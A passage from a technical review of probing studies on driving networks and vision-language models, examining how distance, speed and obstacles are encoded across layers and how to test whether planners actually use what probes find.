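Distance is harder to probe than presence because an object's distance and real size jointly determine its size in the image. For an upright object seen by a simple camera,

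*h* = *fH*/*Z*

where *h* is the object's height in pixels, *H* its real height, *Z* its distance, and *f* the camera's focal length in pixels. The camera in the CARLA study had a 90-degree field of view across 1,920 pixels, so *f* = 960/tan 45° = 960. An adult 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres is 960 × 1.7/20 ≈ 82 pixels high. A toddler 0.85 metres tall at 10 metres is also 82 pixels high. (The team gives 92 pixels as the height of the pedestrian's box at 30 metres, where this formula gives 54 for a 1.7-metre adult. The box may include a margin, or the distance may have a different reference point.)

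Assuming that all pedestrians are the same height therefore leads to errors in estimated distance. *MonoLoco* (2019) and *Perceiving Humans* (2020) calculate the expected error from the natural variation in human height, and *Perceiving Humans* puts it at about 1 metre for a pedestrian 20 metres away. Both treat this as a limit on the accuracy of any single-camera method, but the calculation uses only the person's height, and the image contains other evidence of distance.

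One such cue is where the feet touch the ground. On a flat road, with a level camera at height *Y*, the feet appear *y* = *fY*/*Z* pixels below the horizon. With the camera 1.5 metres up, the adult's feet are 72 pixels below the horizon and the toddler's are 144. A network that combined this cue with pixel height could recover both distance and real height.

### When a "distance" probe measures height

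Suppose a layer has an activation proportional to pixel height and no other information about distance. A researcher fits a probe for 1/*Z* using only adults 1.7 metres tall. The fit is perfect, because for these adults *Z* = 1,632/*h*. Testing on new adults in new towns would not reveal the problem, but testing on toddlers would:

| Person | True distance | Pixel height | Distance from the probe |
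|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.7 m | 10 m | 163 | 10 m |
| Adult, 1.7 m | 20 m | 82 | 20 m |
| Toddler, 0.85 m | 10 m | 82 | 20 m |
| Toddler, 0.85 m | 20 m | 41 | 40 m |

The errors would show that this probe relies on pixel height, but a different layer, or a different direction in the same layer, could still encode distance. Fitting the probe only on adults did not favour such a direction over one that encodes pixel height. The researcher should therefore refit the probe on adults and toddlers at every distance and test it on people of other heights.

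Even then, pixel height still partly predicts distance. In a set with equal numbers of the four cases above, a straight line fitted to pixel height alone explains 47% of the variation in 1/*Z*. A probe on the layer therefore has to outperform a probe given only the pixel measurements, including the position of the feet.

Tilting the camera separates distance from foot position in the image, but varying people's heights does not, because anyone's feet at 20 metres appear at the same height in the frame. If the nose of the car dips by one degree under braking, everything ahead moves about 17 pixels up the image. A rule that assumes a level camera would then place an adult who is 20 metres away at 26 metres.

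Some networks do rely on foot position in this way. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel in a road scene. They pasted objects, mostly cars, into real street images and moved them up to three times as far away. When both size and vertical position changed correctly, so did the estimated distance. When only vertical position changed, the network slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. When only size changed, the estimate did not change.

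MonoDepth also corrected only partly for camera tilt. For every 10 pixels that the horizon moved, the horizon implied by its depth map moved by 6 or 7, and the estimated distances to obstacles changed as well. MonoDepth needs a clear edge where an object meets the ground, so it could have difficulty with a pedestrian whose feet are hidden behind a parked car. The experiment tested the network's output, not its layers, and MonoDepth doesn't drive, but the results show that a network can estimate distances well on ordinary roads without using apparent size.

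### Time to contact

A driver often needs to know how soon the car will reach something, and the image can reveal this without revealing the distance. If the gap closes at a steady speed *v*, differentiating *h* = *fH*/*Z* gives a growth rate of *h*′ = *hv*/*Z* pixels per second. Dividing the height by its growth rate gives

*h*/*h*′ = *Z*/*v*

which is the time to contact. The focal length and the real height cancel out. At 20 metres, with the gap closing at 10 m/s, the adult is 81.6 pixels tall and growing at 40.8 pixels per second, so contact is 2 seconds away. The toddler at 10 metres is just as tall in the image but growing twice as fast, which gives 1 second.

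A layer could therefore encode time to contact without encoding metres or speed separately. A probe for it needs a network that receives either several frames or the car's own speed together with a cue to distance. The growth can also be very small, about 0.65 pixels in a tenth of a second for an adult at 50 metres and the same closing speed.

### Evidence from driving encoders

There is little direct evidence that the layers of a driving network encode distance or size. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) come closest in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained image encoders in several ways, froze them, and fitted linear probes for "affordances", facts about a scene that matter for what the car can do. These included whether a pedestrian or a vehicle was in the car's lane within 10 metres, whether a red light affecting the lane was within the same distance,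 and the car's angle to the lane.

The encoders were trained on up to 50 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot in one town, and the probes were tested in another. The first three result columns show F1 scores multiplied by 100, and the last shows the average error in the car's angle during right turns.

| Training of the encoder | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
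| None | 26 | 50 | 42 | 24.7° |
| Classifying photographs | 37 | 75 | 47 | 25.6° |
| Judging whether two frames are consecutive | 47 | 53 | 53 | 18.8° |
| Imitating the driver | 47 | 81 | 75 | 6.3° |
| Inferring the driver's action from two frames | 49 | 78 | 70 | 3.8° |

Learning to drive made the car's angle and red lights much easier to read from the network. For nearby pedestrians, imitating the driver was no better than judging whether frames were consecutive, which involves no driving actions. When Xiao and colleagues trained the action-inferring encoder on 20 hours of random driving, its pedestrian score was 26, compared with 45 after 20 hours of the autopilot's driving. This makes sense if random actions are unrelated to pedestrians, because detecting pedestrians then wouldn't help the encoder infer the actions.

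These labels combine category, lane and a distance threshold, so success does not show that a probe could tell 12 metres from 30. The encoder also receives the car's speed. Because the autopilot slows for hazards, a probe might partly rely on low speed to detect a nearby vehicle. A probe given only the speed would show how much speed contributes to the scores. The team probed only the encoder's output, so the scores don't show at which layer this information becomes readable.

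Other studies of driving networks are less relevant. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a network that outputs the distance to the car ahead, but it was trained to do so with distance labels. Jeon and colleagues relate a probe's advantage over the raw input to how near another vehicle will later come to the ego vehicle. Their analysis concerns which vehicles a layer encodes best, not whether it encodes their distance.

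### Evidence from other vision networks

Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, studied apparent size for pedestrian detection. The study used AlexNet and VGG16, which classify photographs, and Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines objects. At each position in a layer, a linear rule predicted whether an arm, leg, hand, foot or eye was there. Schwalbe compared rules fitted to people of all sizes with rules fitted separately to people who looked small, medium or large.

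Fitting to a single size helped little and sometimes lowered the score. In the best layers, the weights for one size pointed in much the same direction as those for all sizes, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The weights for the smallest people differed most. Schwalbe concluded that these networks represent body parts mostly independently of size.

This suggests that the detector doesn't recognise legs only at close range, but its layers may still encode size. One direction could encode "leg" and another "large", and the leg rule would work equally well at every size. Testing this would require a probe for pixel height. Schwalbe also converts size categories to distances by assuming that people are 1.7 metres tall, so a nearby toddler would count as a distant adult.

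Networks trained to estimate depth offer more direct evidence. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (You and Tsai, 2021) reports hidden units that respond selectively to certain ranges of depth. *DepthCues* (2024) tests general image models separately on six depth cues, including size and height in the frame, which could help identify the cue behind a successful distance probe.

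The best-controlled probes for distance come from general VLMs, and they predict which of two objects is closer, not how far away each is in metres. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, rendered pairs of objects in which the closer one was equally likely to look larger or smaller, and to be higher or lower in the frame. They averaged each object's image tokens, subtracted one average from the other, and fitted a linear probe to the difference at every layer to predict which object was closer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 74.0% just before the projector, 99.7% at the input to the language model, and at least 97.3% in every later layer. In Gemma-4-12B, accuracy was 66.0% at the language model's input and approached 100% only after the first language layer.

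Neither size nor height in the frame alone could have produced these scores. The probes also depended on the image itself, since their accuracy on photographs where height in the frame was misleading fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when the researchers replaced the image with plain grey. On rendered scenes where height was also misleading, the model named the closer object only 42.8% of the time, even though the correct order could be decoded from its activations in 99.0% of cases. This gap resembles the "cognitive" failure in the road scenes.

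In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) used simple rendered shapes to study objects' positions on the ground, not just their order. Linear probes recovered each object's ground position from the language model's activations in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B about as well as a comparison method that used exact pixel measurements. The necessary information therefore reaches the language model, but the probes may be doing some of the conversion from pixels to ground positions. When the two models drew the scene from above, their maps compressed depth relative to width, keeping only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true depth-to-width ratio.

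## Speed across the layers

One image can be enough to estimate an object's category, size or distance. Speed involves change over time, so a probe's score for speed depends heavily on the network's input. The probe can score well because the network receives several consecutive frames, because it receives a speedometer reading, or because the scene has features that tend to go with fast or slow driving.

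### What a network can know about speed

A network that receives several frames can compare them. When the ego vehicle moves forward, everything fixed to the ground shifts and grows in the image, so nearly every patch carries some evidence of the car's own speed. Another vehicle's speed takes more work. If the ego vehicle drives at speed *v* and the gap to the car ahead is *Z*, the other car's speed is

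*u* = *v* + Δ*Z*/Δ*t*

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 54 km/h, or 15 m/s, and the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 30 to 28 metres in half a second. The car ahead is then travelling at 15 − 4 = 11 m/s, about 40 km/h. To work this out, the network needs the ego vehicle's speed and two distances, and an error of one metre in the change of gap shifts the result by about 7 km/h. A probe that recovers the other car's speed from this evidence shows that the layers have measured movement.

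Many networks also receive the car's speed as a number. A probe can then read the speed from an early layer because the layer has passed the number on, so a successful probe is not evidence that the network infers speed from images. The same applies to the speeds of other vehicles in a planner such as PlanT, which receives them as input.

Even a single photograph contains hints about a car's speed, since a car in a queue at a red light is probably stationary and one on an empty dual carriageway is probably moving. A probe that relies on such cues can score well on average and still fail on a car that has broken down in a fast lane.

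Changing the input separates these cases, and *Speed in the Blind Spot* does this more thoroughly than other work on driving scenes.

### Three speeds in six vision-language models

The study used recorded drives from nuScenes and probed for three speeds: the speed of another vehicle marked with a green box, the ego vehicle's current speed, and the ego vehicle's speed three seconds later. The models received either one front-camera frame or five frames half a second apart. In some runs, the prompt also gave the ego vehicle's current speed. The researchers sorted speeds into stopped (below 1.8 km/h), slow (up to 18 km/h) and moderate (above 18 km/h), and fitted probes on 6,000 samples from the training scenes.

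The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores across six general-purpose models, with probes on the last layer. Random guessing would score about 33.

| Input | Another vehicle | Own speed | Own speed in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 25.6–38.9 | 55.8–62.3 | 54.1–59.5 |
| Five frames | 29.1–49.7 | 74.1–82.3 | 61.8–67.5 |
| One frame and the current speed | 21.8–43.4 | 95.4–97.1 | 68.5–73.3 |

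A single frame raises the score for the car's own speed most of the way from chance to the five-frame score. That gain must come from scene cues, perhaps with some help from motion blur. The four extra frames add 13 to 23 points, depending on the model. Putting the speed in the prompt raises the score above 95, which shows only that the last layer still contains that number.

Other vehicles' speeds are barely readable with any of these inputs. To check whether the models were failing to locate the marked vehicle, the researchers drew its box in all five frames instead of only the last, but the average score of the models' written answers fell by 0.6 points. The models identified the vehicle's type correctly about 74% of the time, although most of the vehicles were cars and many models gave "car" as the answer too often. Locating the vehicle is therefore probably not the main difficulty.

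### Errors in km/h

For three of the models (Cosmos-Reason1, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL), the study also reports how far off the probes and the written answers were. The constant guess is the median speed, which is only 0.7 km/h for other vehicles because 54% of them were stopped.

| Mean absolute error, km/h (five frames) | Another vehicle | Own speed | Own speed in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 11.7 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
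| Written answers, three models | 11.6–15.5 | 10.2–16.8 | 10.6–14.3 |
| Last-layer probes | 9.1 (Qwen3-VL) | 4.7–5.8 | 7.0–8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL after fine-tuning, written answers | 8.8 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL after fine-tuning, probe | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the probes' error for the car's own speed is roughly half that of a constant guess, while the written answers are hardly better than the guess and sometimes much worse. The models therefore encode information about the car's own speed that a developer would miss by looking only at their answers. They encode little about the speed of other vehicles, for which Qwen3-VL's probe improves on the constant guess by only 2.6 km/h.

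As in the CARLA study, the comparison favours the probes, which had labelled examples to learn from. But with five frames, 15.6% of paired answers also contradicted each other, for example when one answer was that the car was stopped and the other was that its speed was 18 km/h or more.

### Where the scores peak

The layer-by-layer curves cover the ego vehicle's current and future speed. In the two Cosmos and two Qwen models, both speeds are already substantially readable at the end of the vision encoder. In InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-Video, readability improves more inside the language model. In all these models, the best layer often comes before the last, so probing only the last layer can underestimate what the network encodes.

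The type of encoder doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-Video have related encoders. The way the frames enter the model may matter more. InternVL2.5 received them as separate images, and an encoder that handles each image alone cannot measure movement between them. The language model would be the first part of InternVL2.5 to process the frames together.

Each curve also combines two different measurements. In the vision encoder, the probe received an average over all image patches, and in the language model it received only the last token. Averaging suits the ego vehicle's speed because forward motion affects the whole image. A jump or dip where the two parts of the curve meet could come from this change in input.

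Future speed tends to become readable in later layers, inside the language model. This might reflect some reasoning about what will happen next, although a linear probe can't distinguish that from a clearer encoding of the current speed or the type of road.

### Shuffling the frames

To test whether the models rely on frame order to judge movement, the researchers kept the current frame last and shuffled the four earlier ones. The models' written answers usually stayed about as accurate. For Qwen3-VL, the own-speed probe scored 77.3 with ordered frames and 76.5 with shuffled ones. The researchers call this a "bag of frames" use of the history, in which order contributes little.

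The network may still use movement. Suppose the car's positions in the five frames are 0, 8, 14, 18 and 20 metres, and shuffling the first four might put them in the order 14, 0, 18, 8. The current frame is still the one at 20 metres, and it most resembles the one at 18 metres, so the car covered about 2 metres in the last half-second. As long as the car only drives forward, a network could recover the speed from how much the frames differ. To recognise that the car is stopped, it only has to detect that all five frames look the same.

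So the test rules out a strong dependence on frame order, but comparing one frame with five is better evidence of whether the extra frames help. The probes do better with five frames, but five frames also give five views of the street. Repeating the current frame five times would control for the number of frames, and using five views of similar streets from different drives would show how much the extra scenery contributes.

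After fine-tuning for own speed, shuffling the frames lowered Qwen3-VL's probe score from 89.0 to 83.6, so the network had come to depend somewhat more on their order. The evidence for future speed is less clear, because the study reports the probe's score with ordered frames before fine-tuning as 61.8 in two tables and 66.5 in another. Shuffling lowered the score by 1.8 points after fine-tuning, compared with either 0.3 or 5.0 points before, depending on which figure is correct. Shuffling barely changed the score for the fine-tuned model's written answers about future speed (72.4 and 72.2).

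### Asking about one car and reading the speed of another

The prompt might determine which speed a layer encodes. To test this, the researchers asked each model about either the ego vehicle or the marked vehicle, then probed for both speeds after each question. These are the median macro-F1 scores across the six models:

| Question put to the model | Probe for own speed | Probe for the other vehicle's speed |
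|---|---|---|
| How fast is the ego vehicle? | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| How fast is the marked vehicle? | 68.3 | 39.2 |

Asking about the other vehicle made its speed harder to read. The researchers infer that these models organise motion information around the ego vehicle regardless of the question.

Cars near each other often move at similar speeds, so a simpler possible explanation is that the probe scores 52.5 on the other vehicle by using the ego vehicle's speed. The models' written answers show a similar dependence. When the prompt gave the ego vehicle's speed along with five frames, the models' estimates of the other vehicle's speed had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the ego vehicle's speed and only 0.34 with the other vehicle's true speed. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) Predicting the other vehicle's speed from the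 ego vehicle's true speed alone would show how much of the 52.5 this dependence could explain.

### Fine-tuning, and a model built for driving

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL separately for each of the three speeds. They did the same with Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA made for driving, using only the part that produces text. They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table gives macro-F1 before and after fine-tuning.

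| Model and measure | Another vehicle | Own speed | Own speed in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, probe | 41.1 → 69.9 | 77.3 → 89.0 | 61.8 → 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, written answers | 30.5 → 71.0 | 40.9 → 90.1 | 51.4 → 72.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, probe | 60.7 → 63.6 | 74.4 → 83.0 | 69.0 → 77.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, written answers | 29.7 → 52.9 | 44.3 → 79.4 | 32.9 → 50.6 |

Before any fine-tuning, other vehicles' speeds were much easier to decode from Alpamayo-1.5's layers than from Qwen3-VL's, although both models answered questions about those speeds equally poorly. The two models have the same type of vision encoder and language model, so training on driving may well explain the difference. However, Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained on data derived from nuScenes, so its training data may have included some of the test material.

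As with a read-out head, training on speed labels pushes the layers to encode speed, so only the scores before fine-tuning show what the network had learned on its own. The improvement for other vehicles also looks smaller in km/h. Qwen3-VL's probe gained 29 points on the three categories, but fine-tuning on speeds in km/h reduced its error only from 9.1 to 8.1. Perhaps the network mainly learned to tell parked cars from moving ones, which it could often do by whether a car was at the kerb.

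### A future speed that needs no forecast

Probes that predict the car's speed three seconds ahead have average errors of 7.0 to 8.3 km/h on these drives. Assuming that the speed will stay the same gives a smaller average error, 4.1 km/h, so the probes' accuracy does not show that the network anticipates events such as a red light or a slowing queue.

The rule starts from the true current speed, but the networks had to estimate it from images, so a fairer comparison includes the error in that estimate. The own-speed probes were off by 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, and the speed changed by 4.1 km/h on average over three seconds. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 6.2 to 7.1 km/h. For the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, errors of 3.0 and 4.1 km/h combine to 5.1 km/h, and the future-speed probe's measured error was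 5.2 km/h. A network that encoded its current speed and made no forecast could therefore produce scores like these.

A researcher could instead test for a forecast by probing for the change in speed. The constant guess would then be zero, with an error of 4.1 km/h, and a probe could only beat it by using information about the scene ahead or the car's present acceleration. Jeon and colleagues follow a similar logic when they score their probes for other vehicles' future positions against the raw input.

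### Speed inside a scenario generator

None of these studies follows speed through every step of a calculation. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) comes closer, but its network generates motorway manoeuvres, such as a car cutting in ahead of the ego vehicle, for testing driver-assistance systems and doesn't drive.

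The network is a variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses a recorded manoeuvre into ten numbers, and the other half, the decoder, turns ten numbers back into a manoeuvre. Each manoeuvre is a series of 100 time steps with the other car's sideways position and its speed. The researchers trained it on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways, then fitted linear probes to the decoder's layers. These are some of the *R*² values:

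| Quantity | Ten numbers | First dense layer | Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Last dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.935 | below 0 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Speed at the end | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.950 | below 0 | 0.942 | 0.981 |
| Change in speed | 0.756 | 0.889 | 0.769 | below 0 | 0.744 | 0.907 |
| Acceleration while changing lane | 0.538 | 0.647 | −0.170 | below 0 | 0.141 | 0.588 |
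| Duration of the lane change | 0.071 | 0.457 | below 0 | below 0 | 0.286 | 0.337 |

(A dense layer is a fully connected one, and "Conv." stands for convolutional.)

Mammen and colleagues interpret the dip in the middle as the decoder keeping the information but changing it to a format that a linear probe can't read. This is doubtful, because a linear probe for the whole output trajectory reached an *R*² of 0.99 or more at every layer, including the one where the speed probes failed. The starting speed is the first value in the trajectory's speed series, so a linear rule that recovers the whole series should recover the starting speed too. An average over the trajectory could hide a few badly predicted values, but the dip may also come from the fitting. One would expect a held-out *R*² below zero from a probe with many inputs that fits its training examples too closely.

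High scores elsewhere in the table are less impressive than they look because, as in the speedometer case, the encoder received the speeds as input. Mammen and colleagues tested how well ordinary compression would do by replacing the ten learned numbers with ten principal components. The best single component predicted the starting speed almost as well as the best learned number (0.711 against 0.760) and predicted the change in speed better (0.767 against 0.501). Altering one of the ten learned numbers changed the speeds the network generated, so the network does respond to what it encodes. The more useful lesson for camera networks is that a quantity can seem to vanish at one layer and return at the next, so a single low point on a curve needs checking before anyone explains it.

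### Planning from the speedometer

A speed input also affects what the rest of the network has to do. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared planners on nuScenes, scoring each by the distance between its planned path and the human driver's. Their Ego-MLP is a small network with no camera input. It receives only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, full camera-based systems that detect objects and map the road.

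| Planner | Distance from the driver's path (average over 3 s) | Planned paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own state | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own state | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

The network with no view of the road scored best on the usual measure. Almost 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. Li and colleagues added a kerb measure, which shows some benefit from UniAD's cameras.

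They then altered VAD's inputs one at a time. When they blanked the images, its detection score fell to zero, but the average distance between its planned path and the driver's rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved the input speed, the distance was 3.19 metres, and with a speed of zero it was about twice that, 6.16 metres. When they set the speed to 100 m/s, the plan was off by 113, 206 and 306 metres after one, two and three seconds. A car holding that speed would cover 100, 200 and 300 metres, so the length of VAD's plan was, in effect, the input speed multiplied by time.

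It is reasonable for the plan to depend partly on speed, because a faster car will be farther along the road in three seconds. The problem is that little else affected the plan. While the speed input was wrong, VAD's detection score stayed at 45.5. A picture drawn from its detections would have shown the surrounding cars in their correct places, alongside a plan to drive 300 metres in three seconds regardless of what was in the way.

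Li and colleagues also drew top-down feature maps for two versions of a simpler planner, one given the car's own state and one not. The bright cells were mostly on the road ahead in the version without the car's state, but clustered around the car and often behind it in the version with it. Li and colleagues conclude that the version given the car's state had learned almost nothing useful from the images. A few drawings can't establish this, though the pattern fits the rest of their results. A probe for the vehicles ahead would have been a better test.

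### What later benchmarks changed

Newer benchmarks make it harder for a plan to score well by just continuing the car's current motion. NAVSIM uses recorded scenes in which other traffic doesn't react, but rates the plan with its own driving score. Bench2Drive has the car follow the plan along simulated routes, so a bad plan takes it somewhere the human driver never went.

A better benchmark can expose the shortcut, but the network may still use it. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blame network design, because many networks mix the car's own state into the top-down features at an early stage. Their AdaptiveAD has one branch that builds its features without the car's own state and another that includes it, and a later module combines the two plans. This design is useful for probing. If a probe can read the car's speed from the first branch's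 features, that information must have come from the cameras, because the speedometer reading never enters that branch.

Removing the speed input may not make a planner rely on the road scene instead. PlanT 2.0, for example, appears to rely on the speed limit.

### A visible obstacle and a plan that ignores it

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcut in Alpamayo-1.5. They rendered pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear probe on the visual features distinguished the two almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve of 0.998), but 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

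On recorded drives, removing the history of the car's own motion changed its planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Across 273 other recorded moments, the planned distance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to a stationary object ahead. The second correlation is less worrying than it seems, because most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb that didn't require braking. Recorded drives hide the problem because human drivers rarely approach a blocked lane at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes.

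They also replayed reconstructed drives in which the car ahead either drove on as recorded or stopped. In 24 of these scenes, only braking could prevent a collision. Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the run in which the car ahead drove on, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes.

The near-perfect probe shows that the network encodes the presence of an obstacle. To brake at the right moment, it also needs to encode that the obstacle isn't moving, and *Speed in the Blind Spot* found speed the hardest quantity to read. Cercola and colleagues had the same difficulty with the replayed drives, where their probes separated vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. Some apparent failures to act on a visible hazard could therefore be failures to encode the other car's speed.

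This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one test, the researchers turned a stopped car 8 metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the model's planned travel distance changed by 0.41 metres.

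## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe could detect an obstacle from the activations of one of Alpamayo-1.5's layers even if the planned path ran into it, because fitting the probe uses only those activations and the labels. The fit doesn't involve the later layers, which turn the activations into a plan.

Suppose a layer has two activations, *a* for anything solid at the edge of the lane and *p* for pedestrians, and the later layers compute the steering value as 0.5*a* + 0*p*. A probe for pedestrians will put all its weight on *p* and may be right every time, but no change to *p* can affect the steering. More generally, let *f* stand for the later layers, *g* for the activations and *w* for the probe's weights. For a small step of size α along *w*,

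*f*(*g* + α*w*) ≈ *f*(*g*) + α ∇*f*·*w*

where ∇*f* lists how much the output changes per unit of each activation. In the example ∇*f* is (0.5, 0) and *w* is (0, 1), so their product is zero and the output stays the same.

A network can keep information that it doesn't use. Training penalises wrong outputs but usually not unused activations, so an encoder that learned to recognise pedestrians from photographs may still do so inside a network that steers by following the kerb. DriveFusionQA may be an example. Theodoridis and colleagues could read the number of pedestrians from its layers, but altering that number there rarely changed the network's description.

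### Adding the probe's direction to the activations

To find out whether the later layers respond to what the probe reads, a researcher can run the network, change the activations along the probe's direction partway through, and let the remaining layers continue from the changed values:

*g*′ = *g* + α*w*

For example, a layer might have two activations for the car in the next lane, *g* = (0.5, 1.0). A probe with weights *w* = (0.6, 0.8) predicts that the car will cut in when *w*·*g* exceeds 1.5, and *w*·*g* is currently 1.1. The later layers set the planned speed to 12 − 4 × ReLU(*g*₁ + *g*₂ − 3) metres per second. In ordinary traffic, neither activation exceeds 4.

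| Strength α | Activations *g*′ | Probe's score | Planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.1 | 12 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.8, 1.4 | 1.6 | 12 m/s |
| 2 | 1.7, 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.8 m/s |
| 10 | 6.5, 9.0 | 11.1 | −38 m/s |

With α = 0.5, the probe's output changes but the plan doesn't, because the sum of the activations is still below the threshold at which the later layers respond. Testing only this value would wrongly suggest that cut-ins don't affect the plan. With α = 2, the car slows, and both activations are still in their normal range. With α = 10, both are far outside it, and the planned speed is −38 m/s. This isn't evidence about cut-ins, because adding 10 to the first activation alone would also give a nonsensical speed (−22 m/s).

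It therefore helps to try edits of several sizes and to set the size by something other than whether the edit succeeds. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaces one object with another inside a network and scales each edit by how strongly the activations already point along the first object's direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) runs language models on two matched prompts and tests whether an edit still works when it is the same size as the natural difference between the prompts' activations. A driving researcher could get such a difference from two simulated scenes that are identical except that a car cuts in in one of them.

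The probe's weights may also be the wrong direction to add. Suppose one activation is *s* + *n* and another is *n*, where *s* is 1 if the car will cut in and 0 otherwise, and *n* depends on the light. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation removes the effect of the light. But a cut-in changes the activations by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) also lowers the second activation, which may affect later layers as a change in the light would. The average difference between scenes with and without a cut-in is (1, 0), provided the light is the same on average in both.

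### What three driving models encode about other cars

Jeon and colleagues applied this kind of edit to three driving models after running many probes. The first model learned by imitating recorded drivers (behaviour cloning), and the second by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The third, SMART, forecasts the movements of many road users at once, so the researchers chose one vehicle as the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbour as the other vehicle. All three models receive lists of vehicles and map features rather than camera images.

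The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose recordings last nine seconds at ten steps per second. For the first two models, the researchers excluded scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which left about 90,000. They trained the cloned driver on 100 to 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning driver on 100 to 10,000.

The probes predicted which cell of an 8 × 8 grid a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. The grid was centred on the ego vehicle, and each cell was 12.5 metres square. The table gives each probe's macro-F1 minus that of a probe on the raw input, in points out of 100.

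| Model and training scenes | Other vehicle, 1 s ahead | Other vehicle, 4 s ahead | Ego vehicle, 1 s ahead | Ego vehicle, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| Cloned, 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Cloned, 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 22.1 | 12.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 5.6 | −0.8 | 28.9 | 27.7 |

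The ego vehicle's future is much easier to read from the models than the futures of other vehicles. For the cloned driver, total F1 exceeded 50 points for the ego vehicle but stayed below 10 for other vehicles. In the cloned driver trained on the most scenes, other vehicles' positions were easier to read from an early layer than a late one, while the ego vehicle's position one second ahead was easier to read from the late layer. This is consistent with the network gradually turning information about traffic into a plan, but it doesn't establish that the plan depends on that information.

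The cloned driver's collision rate in new scenes fell from 18.3% with 100 training scenes to 7.3% with 5,000, and then hardly changed, while the probe's gain for other vehicles levelled off at about 10,000 scenes. Collision rate and probe gain do not always improve together, however. The reinforcement-learning driver's collision rate fell from 9.1% to 2.3%, the lowest of these drivers, but by then its layers gave no advantage over the raw input for predicting other vehicles four seconds ahead. This may be partly because its simulated traffic is easier to predict from the raw input.

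Some vehicles matter more to a driver than others, so Jeon and colleagues also compared the probe's advantage with how close each vehicle would be one second later. With 100 training scenes, the two were only weakly related. With 10,000 or more, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be nearby. But the models did not distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those that were moving away, which a driver needs to do.

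### The last second before a collision

The researchers then looked at episodes that ended in a crash. For each grid cell, they calculated the relative change in the probability the probe assigned to it, (*w* − *a*)/*a*, where *w* is the average probability over a ten-step window shortly before the crash and *a* is the cell's average over whole episodes. They plotted these changes as heatmaps for 40, 30, 20 and 10 steps before the crash.

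In the cloned driver, the signal was weak and scattered until the last ten steps (one second), when it concentrated near the ego vehicle. At 60 km/h a car covers about 17 metres in that second, but needs about 20 metres to stop even when braking hard at 7 m/s². The reinforcement-learning driver showed a similar pattern, although it crashed so rarely that many cells had fewer than 100 cases and the researchers left them out.

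Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models emphasise the dangerous vehicle too late. That is a fair description of these crashes, but the sample excludes episodes in which a model noticed a car early and braked in time. A model that usually anticipates danger could therefore produce the same heatmaps from its few failures. Comparing the crashes with near misses, in which a similar car approached but the model avoided it, would show whether early detection is associated with avoiding a collision.

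### Correcting a prediction inside the network

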